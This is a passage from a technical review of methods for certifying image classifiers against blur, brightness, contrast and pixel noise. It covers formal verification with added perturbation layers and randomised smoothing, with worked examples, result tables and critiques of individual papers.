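The entries of $A$ sum to 0 and those of $B$ sum to 1, so the kernel sums to 1 at every $z$ and never brightens the image as a whole. Suppose a pixel has value 0.2, its upper-right neighbour 0.8 and its lower-left neighbour 0.2. Its weight in the new layer is $(0.8 - 0.4 + 0.2)/3 = 0.2$, and its constant is 0.2. The pixel becomes $0.2 + 0.2z$, which reaches 0.4 at full blur.

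#### Results

Brückner and Lomuscio first ran the neighbourhood method on 197 test cases across four sets of networks. It proved robustness in none of them at any kernel size from 3 to 9. The verifier nearly always found a counterexample within the pixel limits, though these images need not be blurs of the original. On the MNIST networks, the new method, which uses interpolated kernels, proved 44 of 45 cases for a 3 × 3 box blur at full strength. The difference is large, though the comparison isn't quite like for like, because the neighbourhood method tries to cover every kernel at once, while an interpolated kernel covers one kind of blur.

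The largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters, tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. The table shows the number of images with a proof of robustness for all strengths from 0 to 1.

| Kernel size | Box blur | Vertical motion | Horizontal motion | Motion at 45° | Motion at 135° | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 35 | 46 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 34 | 26 | 23 | 43 |
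| 7 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 21 | 40 |

The verifier found a counterexample for every image it couldn't prove robust, so none remained undecided and the table gives the exact worst-case result for these 50 images. The 10 out of 50 result is only a rough estimate for all the images this network classifies correctly, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. Runs took between one and five minutes per image on average.

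Limiting the strength allows many more proofs. For box blur at size 9, the number rises from 10 at full strength to 37 when $z$ is at most 0.6 and 46 when $z$ is at most 0.2.

Sharpening did much less harm than blur, although the two changes are similar in size. Box blur adds the local average minus the pixel's own value to each pixel. Sharpening does almost the reverse, adding the pixel's value minus a local average. The direction of the change therefore probably explains most of the gap between 10 and 40 proofs. Brückner and Lomuscio suggest that blur removes information while sharpening strengthens edges.

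On the MNIST networks, the results also depended on the direction of motion. At size 9 and full strength, the verifier proved robustness in 36 of 45 cases for horizontal motion, 26 for vertical motion, and 16 and 13 for the two diagonals. The diagonal counts are lower partly because nine pixels along a diagonal make a streak about 1.4 times as long as nine pixels in a row. Horizontal and vertical streaks are the same length, so the gap between those two counts reflects a weakness of these networks. The paper's 0° kernel blurs vertically, which matters for anyone comparing the published figures by angle.

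### What lies between the sharp and the blurred image

With one parameter, the proof covers the images on a straight line from the sharp picture to the fully blurred one. Each is a weighted average of the two. A real blur of intermediate width may not lie on this line, so the proof may not cover it.

A five-pixel blur at $z = 5/6$ spreads the brightness of a one-pixel-wide white line as $[\tfrac16, \tfrac16, \tfrac13, \tfrac16, \tfrac16]$, while a true three-pixel blur spreads it as $[0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0]$. The centre is equally bright in both, but no value of $z$ makes the five-pixel kernel produce the three-pixel blur, because its outer weights vanish only when there is no blur. A proof for the five-pixel kernel therefore doesn't cover the milder three-pixel one.

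A tester can reduce this gap by running several proofs in a chain, from sharp to size 3, from size 3 to size 5, and so on. The formula allows it, with the smaller kernel as $B$ and the difference between the two kernels as $A$. For steady motion along a row of pixels, the chain closes the gap completely. A centred streak of length $L$ between 3 and 5 pixels gives each of the three middle pixels a weight of $1/L$ and each end pixel $(L-3)/(2L)$. That is exactly the mixture of the two kernels at

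$$z = \frac{5(L-3)}{2L}.$$

The weights of a Gaussian blur follow a curve as its width increases, so short straight segments approximate the real blurs closely but don't include all of them.

Adding parameters is another option, but it can allow unrealistic images. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* uses the same one-parameter layer, written as $z(P * x - x) + x$ for a kernel $P$. According to the paper, this layer doesn't cover kernels whose entries change in other ways. With several free variables, the entries may no longer add up to 1, and the verifier can return counterexamples that aren't valid blurs.

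#### Clipping and rounding

A linear layer doesn't clip pixel values, so a brightness shift can push them above 1. A proof about such an image doesn't guarantee anything about the clipped version in an image file, and a counterexample may no longer be one after the software clips it.

Sharpening can push pixel values outside the valid range, whereas blur with non-negative weights can't, because averages stay within the original range. Under the 3 × 3 sharpening kernel, a white pixel with one black neighbour and three white ones becomes $2 - \tfrac34 = 1.25$, above the maximum of 1. Brückner and Lomuscio's layer has no clipping step, so some of their sharpening proofs may concern images with invalid pixel values.

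Two ReLUs per pixel would add the missing step:

$$\text{clip}(v) = \text{ReLU}(v) - \text{ReLU}(v-1).$$

These extra units make the verifier's work harder only for pixels that might leave the range, since for all others the formula remains linear.

Rounding to whole brightness levels also moves an image off the line, by up to 0.002 per pixel. That is much smaller than the blur, but it matters if the guarantee has to cover saved image files. For a brightness shift alone, running the classifier on every whole-number shift avoids both problems and needs no verifier.

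### A runway classifier at Airbus

Elboher and colleagues applied the layer to a prototype that labels images taken from a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or "nothing there". The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

For each correctly classified image, they considered 30 combinations of brightness range and pixel-wise bound. A proof for one range also holds for every smaller range inside it, and a counterexample in one range also lies in every larger range that includes it. The verifier therefore only has to find where proofs give way to counterexamples, which saved 59% of the runs. The same reasoning lets them use a halving search for contrast. *DeepCert*'s halving search could miss a band of failures because it tested single haze levels, but here each step covers the whole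 range up to a given level.

The table gives the number of images with a proof, out of the 1,097 whose analysis finished within 80 hours.

| Pixel-wise bound | No shift | Shift up to ±0.1 | Shift up to ±0.3 | Shift up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 1,013 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 194 | 100 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness changes. The reverse result was hardly possible at equal limits, because every brightness shift of up to 0.1 also falls within the pixel-wise noise bound of 0.1, so any shift that fools the network counts against it in both tests. The experiment does show how large the gap is, with 1,073 robustness proofs for brightness shifts and 14 for pixel-wise noise.

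The "noise" in this study is also the worst possible pattern within the bound, not random grain. Elboher and colleagues compare it with thermal noise and other sensor effects, but the low counts don't show that such noise would fool the classifier. A missing proof doesn't always mean a failure, either. With a bound of 0.05 and no shift, the verifier found counterexamples for 325 images and left 537 undecided.

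For contrast, it proved robustness for 1,103 of the 1,145 images when the factor could vary by 0.1 in either direction, 839 at 0.5 and 241 at 0.9. The widest range includes a factor of 0.1, which leaves an image almost uniformly grey, so some of the failures there may be excusable. The brightness range can produce invalid pixel values. Darkening by 0.5 takes a pixel of value 0.26, the mean in the contrast test, to −0.24, and the added layer doesn't clip it.

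### Larger test sets and a real sensor

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* tests a tool called VeriS on spoken commands, heart signals and images. VeriS adds the perturbation layer to the network and passes the result to an existing verifier. It solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%). A problem counts as solved if the verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so the figure measures how often the verifier reached a decision, not how robust the networks are.

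The 1,620 image problems test three networks, with up to 2.5 million parameters, against motion blur. Each problem has a time limit of 30 seconds.

| Blur strength | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 523 | 17 | 0 |
| Up to 0.5 | 374 | 145 | 21 |
| Up to 1 | 202 | 294 | 44 |

At full strength, VeriS decided 92% of the problems, but only 37% of them ended in a proof.

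VeriS also covers a change that isn't linear in its parameter. Stretching and compressing a sound in time requires weights that contain absolute values, which verifiers handle poorly. VeriS rewrites each absolute value as $|v| = \text{ReLU}(v) + \text{ReLU}(-v)$. This made some of the problems solvable, but the added layers contain millions of units, and VeriS decided only 49% of the time-stretching problems.

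*veriFIRE* goes further and uses four parameters. The system detects wildfires in infrared images taken from an aircraft. A distant new fire is smaller than a pixel, so its shape on the sensor depends mostly on the lens, which differs slightly from unit to unit. The manufacturer's blur model takes the fire's position within the pixel (two numbers), its intensity, and the width of the blur, and returns a patch of 5 × 5 pixels.

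The model's formula is too complex for current verifiers, so the team placed the small network that imitates it in front of the detector, with a fixed layer that adds the patch to a real background image. The verifier then had to prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every allowed combination of the four parameters.

With a limit of four hours per image on one GPU, the verifier proved 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. These add up to 2,011 cases, although the description of the set-up gives 1,698. The verifier took 44 seconds on average to find a counterexample and more than two hours to complete a proof. The published average of 2,188 seconds over all cases matches the other figures only if each timeout counts as zero. If each timeout counts as four hours, the average is about three hours.

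A simpler test on the same detector varied only the fire's intensity and checked whether a stronger fire could ever lower the score. The verifier decided all 2,011 cases, taking under four minutes each on average. It proved that the score could not drop in 1,134 cases and found counterexamples in the other 877. The blur test was probably harder largely because it had more parameters, but the blur network also adds nonlinear units.

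The blur proofs depend on how well that network imitates the manufacturer's model. Its training and validation errors were below the sensor's noise level. But validation covered only a sample of settings, so the network could be less accurate at settings between them. The team plans to verify the blur network as well. Until then, each proof covers the blur the network produces, which may differ from the sensor's.

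### Network sizes and the reliability of the tools

The 2026 verification competition included CIFAR-100 classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, however, so the network's size alone doesn't show that the competing tools can prove robustness to larger changes. Another benchmark, which more closely resembles a perturbation family, feeds the output of a five-input image generator into a second network. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters. For classifiers these tools can't verify, random sampling can provide a probabilistic certificate instead of a proof.

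The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without splitting, decided 1,551. It ran without a GPU, which explains part of the gap.

Proofs over separate pixel changes still take a lot of computation, even for networks trained to make them easier. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks. At the usual bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of them was proved robust on 35.5% of test images, and its accuracy on clean images was only 57.2%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of the 60,000 test cases within 1,000 seconds.

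Verifiers can also be wrong. The VeriS experiments used two, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. A tester can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it, but a false proof is harder to spot, so running a second verifier on the same problem is a sensible precaution.

Rounding adds some uncertainty near the decision boundary, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while the deployed network rounds every intermediate result. Since 2026, a counterexample in the competition has had to satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output breaks the required property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it can't overrule another tool's proof. A cautious tester can have the verifier check for a margin slightly above zero, so that small rounding errors can't change the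 label. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

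## Certifying large classifiers by random sampling

Randomised smoothing works with a classifier of any size and design, but its guarantees hold only with high probability. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the network inside it is the base classifier. If a large enough majority of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed classifier must also give that label to every image within a certain distance of the original.

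### The radius for pixel noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out that distance for independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the base classifier gives noisy copies the top label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed label then stays the same under every change of Euclidean length less than

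$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$ and 2.33 for $p = 0.99$. Testers usually set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which gives $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

The formula holds because moving the image moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. After a short move, the old and new distributions of copies still overlap heavily, so the share of copies with a given label can't change much. The worst possible base classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move, and $R$ is the length of the move at which this classifier gives the original label to only half the copies.

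For example, if $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, then $p_A$ is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, so $R = 0.5 \times 2.29 \approx 1.15$.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a uniform brightness shift of $b$ has length $\sqrt{150{,}528}\;b \approx 388\,b$. The radius of 1.15 therefore covers shifts up to 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. A shift of 0.1 has a length of about 39.

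The next table gives the ImageNet results of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, along with the largest uniform shift that fits within each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean images | Largest uniform shift, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
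| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, so certifying a brightness shift of 0.1 would take noise with a standard deviation above 10, far too much for images whose values run from 0 to 1. A better proof can't give a larger radius from the same two probabilities, because for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with those probabilities would let the smoothed label flip. The smoothed classifier may well withstand the brightness shift, but its answers under pixel noise aren't enough to prove it.

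### Sampling the blur or brightness itself

In *TSS* (2021), Li, Weber and colleagues randomise the parameters of the perturbation family instead of the pixels. To certify a classifier against brightness changes, they classify many copies of the image, each with a different random brightness shift, and again take the most common label.

Brightness shifts add up. If the image has already been shifted by $b$ and the smoothed classifier adds a random shift with standard deviation $\tau$, the total is a normal variable centred on $b$. This is the earlier problem with one dimension in place of 150,528, so the label can't change as long as

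$$|b| < \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $\tau = 0.3$ and $p_A = 0.989$, the limit is 0.69, more than 200 times the shift that pixel noise could certify. Certifying every shift up to 0.4 requires the classifier to give at least 91% of the copies the same label.

The argument needs a rule for combining the unknown change with the random one. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur meets this condition because squared widths add. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 is a blur of width 5, since $9 + 16 = 25$. The method therefore draws the squared width at random. A blur can't be negative, so an exponential distribution suits it better than a Gaussian. If the random squared widths have mean $m$, the certificate covers any blur with squared width below

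$$m \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)}.$$

At $p_A = 0.989$ this is $3.8m$. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give a limit of $2.3m$.

Brightness and contrast don't combine so simply. Li and colleagues write the pair as $e^k(x+b)$, which adds $b$ and then multiplies by a contrast factor $e^k$. Applying it twice gives

$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big) = e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1}b_2\big).$$

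The exponents add, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. If the unknown change halves the contrast, each random shift is effectively doubled, so the shifts no longer follow the distribution the tester sampled from. The proof has to correct for this. Under a contrast factor of 0.6, a measured share of 99% guarantees only 88%. Suppose $k$ and $b$ both have a standard deviation of 0.6. A shift of 0.4 followed by that contrast factor then has a distance of 0.94. The corrected share allows a distance of 1.16, so the certificate covers this combined change.

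The table gives the 2021 ImageNet results for 500 images. The ordinary network scored 74.4% on clean images. The last two columns give accuracy under the stronger of two searches for a harmful setting.

| Change | Range | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Width up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
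| Contrast and brightness | ±40% and ±0.4 | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Both of these, blur and sideways shifts | Narrower ranges | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy of each smoothed classifier on these images lies between its "certified" and "attacked" figures, apart from the small chance of a wrong certificate. The two figures differ by at most one percentage point for blur or brightness alone, so the certified figure is close to the true worst-case accuracy. For all four changes together, they differ by 15 points.

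The contrast factor here scales pixel values around black, so on its own it acts like the exposure change described earlier. But the combined range of ±40% contrast and ±0.4 brightness also includes scaling around mid-grey by factors from 0.6 to 1.4, because this requires a brightness shift of at most 0.2 in either direction.

Clipping is a bigger problem, because none of these formulas include it. Once highlights have clipped, two successive brightness shifts no longer equal a single shift by their sum, so the 70.0% is not strictly a guarantee for image files. Fischer, Baader and Vechev had already pointed out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that rounding and interpolation stop image transformations from combining exactly. For rotation, where interpolation causes the error, Li and colleagues sample many angles and bound the difference between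 images rotated by neighbouring angles.

### General Lipschitz

Applying gamma correction twice gives another gamma correction, since $(x^p)^q = x^{pq}$. Adding a contrast factor $c$ gives $c\,x^p$, and applying this combined transformation twice gives $c_2 c_1^{p_2} x^{p_1 p_2}$, where the second exponent also changes the first contrast factor. Working out a separate proof for every such mixture is slow. In *General Lipschitz* (2024), Korzh, Pautov and colleagues replace these proofs with a numerical procedure for any mixture of resolvable transformations.

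A Lipschitz function is one whose rate of change has a fixed limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in guarantees, explains that under ordinary smoothing, if $h$ is the probability of a label, moving the image by one unit of length changes $\Phi^{-1}(h)$ by at most $1/\sigma$. Korzh and colleagues look for a similar limit on how fast $h$ can fall as the parameters $\beta$ of a blur or tone change move away from the values that leave the image unchanged.

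At each of a grid of settings, their program draws random parameters and works out which base classifier would lose the label fastest. From these slopes it computes a cost $\hat g(\beta)$, which accumulates along the path from no change to $\beta$, and a function $\xi$ that turns the label's probability into a budget. The certificate holds if the cost is below the budget:

$$\hat g(\beta) < \xi(\tfrac12) - \xi(1-h).$$

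For a Gaussian brightness shift, $\hat g(\beta) = |\beta|$ and $\xi(h) = \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(h)$, which gives the *TSS* condition again.

On ImageNet, the new method certified 69% of images for brightness, against 68% for *TSS*, and 62% for brightness with contrast, against 59%. Both certified 59% for blur. These differences are too small to matter with 500 test images. The new method's main advantage is that it covers more kinds of change. It certified 66% for gamma between 1 and 2, compared with 54% for an earlier specialised method, and 62% for gamma combined with contrast, which no other method in the comparison could handle. It still performs poorly on some combinations. For contrast, brightness and sideways shifts together, it certified 6%, because with so much random alteration the classifier often labels fewer than half of the copies correctly.

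Two details weaken these certificates. The stated 99.9% confidence covers the estimate of $h$ but not the numerical error in $\hat g$ and $\xi$, although Korzh and colleagues find that this error has little effect once the samples are large. Their accuracy for a range is the lowest share of images certified at any single setting. The share certified at every setting may be lower because different images can fail at different settings, which is also why the order of minimum and average matters in worst-case accuracy.

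General Lipschitz works only for resolvable transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) handles others, such as zoom blur and pixelation, by training a second network to approximate the transformation and certifying the classifier against that approximation.

More recent work has mostly applied smoothing to other problems. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) averages a classifier's answers over computer-generated viewpoints of a radar image, and reports better accuracy under attack than with pixel smoothing. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies models against simultaneous changes to text and image.

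### Different noise for different pixels

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, keep pixel noise but let its strength vary across the image. Their method, UCAN, can put less noise on the pixels that matter most to the classifier. If pixel value $i$ has noise of standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the certificate covers every change $\delta$ with

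$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\delta_i/\sigma_i)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The covered region is stretched along the noisier pixels. The largest ordinary ball inside it has a radius set by the smallest $\sigma_i$.

The draws are still independent, so the guarantee does not cover brightness changes. If half the values have $\sigma_i = 0.5$ and the other half $\sigma_i = 1$, a share of 0.989 covers a uniform shift of 0.0037, still just under one brightness step.

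UCAN's theorem also allows correlated noise, described by a full matrix, but Hong and colleagues set this aside because the matrix for an ImageNet picture would have about 23 billion entries. They mention simpler matrices, and one of these would be enough for brightness. It corresponds to adding the same random number, with standard deviation 0.3, to every pixel on top of the independent noise. By the same theorem, a share of 0.989 would then cover uniform shifts of up to 0.69, as in *TSS*. The hard part would be training a base classifier that reaches that share under both kinds of noise.

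### Confidence and cost

A sampled certificate can be wrong by chance, unlike an exact proof with a perturbation layer in front of the network. If 500 images are each certified at 99.9% confidence, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be as high as 39%. *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks with exact guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more samples. The claim about samples is too strong for typical cases. In the worked example, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies shrinks the radius by less than 1%.

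The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone relying on it has to deploy that classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the smoothed classifier tends to perform poorly unless the base classifier is robust to the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained their base classifier on noisy images. Korzh and colleagues likewise trained on each kind of change before certifying against it, so the accuracies they report do not all come from one network.

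Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. Korzh and colleagues used 1,000 copies per certificate. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100,000 lowers the largest radius that can be certified with Gaussian noise from about 3.8 to 2.4 standard deviations.

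In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They tune a quick check on sample images so that, on average over future images, it approves a changed label at most 5% of the time. Including the runs that choose the label, this takes 51 runs per image instead of 2,000. It certified 56% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 70% for full smoothing. The 5% limit applies to the average, not to any particular image. The pixel changes covered had a length of at most 0.14, equal to shifting every pixel by a tenth of a brightness step.

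### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that the label stays the same for nearby images, but that label may be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one. Each certificate covers one threat model, and an attacker can use another.

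They accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other safeguards.

The objection matters less in a laboratory test, because the tester knows that the image was unaltered, and certified accuracy counts it only if its label is correct. In use, nobody knows whether the image was altered or whether its label is correct. A brightness certificate works in both directions, so if it covers the shift that a received image has undergone, the unshifted image would have got the same label. A blur certificate covers only further blurring. To learn whether blur has already changed the label, the user would need a certificate for every image that blurring could have turned into the received one. Zargarbashi and colleagues call such a set the inverse ball, and the blur certificates in *TSS* don't cover it.

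## Testing blur and pixel noise together

A moving camera in a dim room produces both blur and noise. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of vision-language models, lists poor lighting among the causes of electronic noise. Poor lighting also calls for a longer exposure, during which the camera or the object can move and blur the image.

 

In the earlier motion-blur example, an exposure of 1/50 second left a streak of 10 pixels. If each pixel collects about 100 photons in that time, the random arrival of light causes noise of about 10%. At 1/200 second the streak shrinks to 2.5 pixels, but each pixel collects only 25 photons and the noise rises to 20%. At a fixed light level, noise falls as the streak gets longer, so a realistic test should vary the two together rather than just pair the worst of each.

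Even benchmarks that apply one corruption at a time mix effects a little. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image also has slight compression damage.

### Why passing both tests isn't enough

Part of a classifier can withstand blur and pixel noise separately but often fail when they are combined. Suppose it checks which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter, and the two differ by 0.5 across an edge. A three-pixel blur reduces the difference to 0.17, but the same pixel stays brighter. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sharp image changes which pixel is brighter about once in 5,000 draws. Adding the same noise after the blur does so 12% of the time.

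Separate proofs for blur and pixel noise leave the same gap. A proof for blur covers the blurred versions of an image, and a proof for pixel noise covers images close to the sharp original, so an image that is both blurred and noisy is usually covered by neither.

Two effects can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) estimates how much a robot's risk of failure would fall without a given corruption. For a robot-control model called OpenVLA, correcting the lighting alone lowered the risk by 0.04 and correcting the camera's viewpoint alone lowered it by 0.19, but correcting both lowered it by 0.86, because either problem was enough to cause failure. An engineer who fixes one problem at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters much to OpenVLA. Another model, π0.5, was sensitive mainly to blur, and the effects of different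 corruptions on it were mostly additive.

### VeriDou

Duong and colleagues built VeriDou, a verification tool for combined blur and pixel noise. It gives every kernel entry its own variable, whereas Brückner and Lomuscio's interpolated kernels change all entries together. The separate variables are justified because mixing a horizontal streak with a diagonal one produces two faint crossing streaks instead of a single streak at an angle in between.

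Let $U_{ij}$ be a kernel with a single 1 at position $(i,j)$ and zeros elsewhere. Applying it just shifts the image by a few pixels. VeriDou allows all images of the form

$$x' = x + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(x * U_{ij}) + c \odot r.$$

Each $z_{ij}$ sets how much of one shifted copy to add. The noise $r$ has a separate value between −0.04 and 0.04 for each pixel, and $c$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects which pixels receive the noise. For a fixed image, the formula is linear in $z$ and $r$, so one added layer can produce both the blur and the noise, and an ordinary verifier can handle the combined network.

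With a 5 × 5 kernel and a CIFAR-sized photograph, the layer has up to 25 inputs for the kernel and 3,072 for the noise, whereas an interpolated blur has one. With this many inputs, splitting the range of each one is no longer practical.

The evaluation covers 14,340 problems on five networks with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters. Each problem had a 30-second time limit. The next table shows the published counts for horizontal motion blur (0°) with the α,β-CROWN verifier.

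| Allowed changes | Proved | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolated kernels | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel entries | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free entries, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

The share of problems proved robust falls from 56% in the first row to 17% in the last. Undecided problems may or may not be robust, so the true share is between 56% and 76% in the first row and between 17% and 31% in the last. These ranges don't overlap, so the undecided problems alone can't explain the drop. The drop also appears at all seven angles tested and with two other verifiers.

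A second set of results covers ranges of angles, but its failure rates aren't comparable with the single-angle rates. Interpolated kernels for 0°, 15° and 30° together failed on 48 of 270 problems (18%), while the 30° kernel alone failed on 93 of 300 (31%). On the same problems, a family that includes the 30° kernel would fail at least as often as that kernel alone, so the two sets must differ in more than the angles.

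### What the extra failures mean

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that look robust to blur become vulnerable when pixel noise is added. Some increase in failures was inevitable, because allowing more changes can never remove failures. The size of the increase is informative only if the additional images this allows are plausible and the tester knows which part of the change caused the failures.

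The published table has no row for noise alone. The last row allows every pixel-wise change up to 0.04, which is more than the usual bound of 8/255, and many networks fail under that bound without any blur. An author copy of the paper gives failure rates of 0 to 20% for noise alone, but the same copy lists those rates for an experiment with a bound of 0.01, a quarter of the bound in the combined test. The 86 extra failures between the second and fourth rows may therefore have little to do with the interaction of blur and noise.

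#### A blur that brightens

Free kernel entries need not add up to 1. In the paper's 5 × 5 example, a streak may turn from 0° to 45°, and the 11 entries it could cross each range from 0 to 1/5. The definition adds these entries to the identity kernel, which leaves an image unchanged and has a 1 in the centre. The weights can then add up to as much as

$$1 + 11 \times \tfrac15 = 3.2,$$

which turns a uniform grey of 0.3 into 0.96. The example as printed omits the identity kernel. Without it, the sum ranges from 0 to 2.2, so the family includes a completely black image. If the experiments had used that version, a classifier could have been proved robust for at most one class, since a black image can have only one label. The number of proofs makes this unlikely.

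With the identity kernel included, the example contains no true motion blur at all. Raising the four other entries in the middle row to 1/5 gives

$$\big(\tfrac15,\; \tfrac15,\; 1,\; \tfrac15,\; \tfrac15\big) = 1.8 \times \big(\tfrac19,\; \tfrac19,\; \tfrac59,\; \tfrac19,\; \tfrac19\big).$$

This is a horizontal blur at 56% strength that also makes the image 80% brighter. A network that fails on it may have failed because of the added brightness. The experiments may have used different kernel ranges from the example, but limiting each kernel entry separately doesn't keep the entries' sum at 1.

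#### The containment proof

The paper offers a proof that free kernels include every interpolated kernel. The proof derives the value of each free entry that reproduces a given interpolated kernel, but does not check that this value is within the allowed range. For a horizontal blur of strength $s$, the centre weight must fall from 1 to $1 - 0.8s$, so the centre variable must equal $-0.8s$. The example allows only values from 0 to 0.2, so the two families share only the kernel that leaves the image unchanged.

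The theorem holds if the ranges are wide enough or unlimited. With the example's ranges, the second row of the table would not describe a larger set than the first, and its 47 extra failures would come from a different set of images. The last three rows are nested, since each allows everything in the row above it.

Both problems have a simple remedy. A tester can add the difference between each shifted copy and the original, instead of the copy itself:

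$$x' = x + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(x * U_{ij} - x) + c \odot r.$$

The kernel's weights now add up to 1 for all values of $z$, and the layer is still linear. The weights stay non-negative if every $z_{ij}$ is at least zero and the sum of all $z_{ij}$ is at most 1. Brückner and Lomuscio designed their interpolated kernels to preserve properties like these.

#### Noise before or after the blur

Duong and colleagues state that the order of blur and noise changes the pattern but leaves the form of the combined network identical. Writing out the other order shows a difference. If the noise comes first, the kernel also blurs the noise:

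$$x' = x + r + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(x * U_{ij}) + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(r * U_{ij}).$$

The last sum multiplies kernel variables by noise variables, so a single linear layer can't represent it.

For a proper blur, whose weights add up to 1, a proof for blur followed by noise also covers noise followed by blur, because averaging noise values between −0.04 and 0.04 gives another value in that range. If the weights add up to 3.2, however, noise of 0.04 before the blur can grow to 0.128, which is outside the range the proof covers. VeriDou adds the noise after the blur. This order also matches a camera, where the image moves across the sensor before the sensor adds electronic noise.

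#### Does the similarity filter help?

The comparison of failure rates across the five networks counts only counterexamples within an LPIPS distance of 0.4 from the original, to keep them visually similar. This partly addresses the concern that the verifier has destroyed the image. It doesn't show that the change is a blur, because a change in brightness or contrast can also stay within the limit.

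The filter also runs only after the search, so if the verifier returns a dissimilar counterexample, a similar one may still exist. Every row in the table above adds up to 300 with no column for rejected counterexamples, so those counts may be unfiltered.

A more direct check uses the values of $z$ and $r$ that the verifier returns. The tester can divide the kernel by the sum of its weights and run the classifier on the blur alone, the noise alone and both together. If the classifier fails only on the combination, the counterexample supports the paper's argument. If the failure disappears when the weights add up to 1, brightness was probably responsible.

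### Chains of ordinary corruptions

A tester who doesn't need proofs can apply several changes one after another and count the errors. Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, combined salt-and-pepper noise with either Gaussian noise or rotation, in both orders. They trained three kinds of network on nine versions of a small CIFAR-10 training set and tested each on 69 image sets, none of them blurred.

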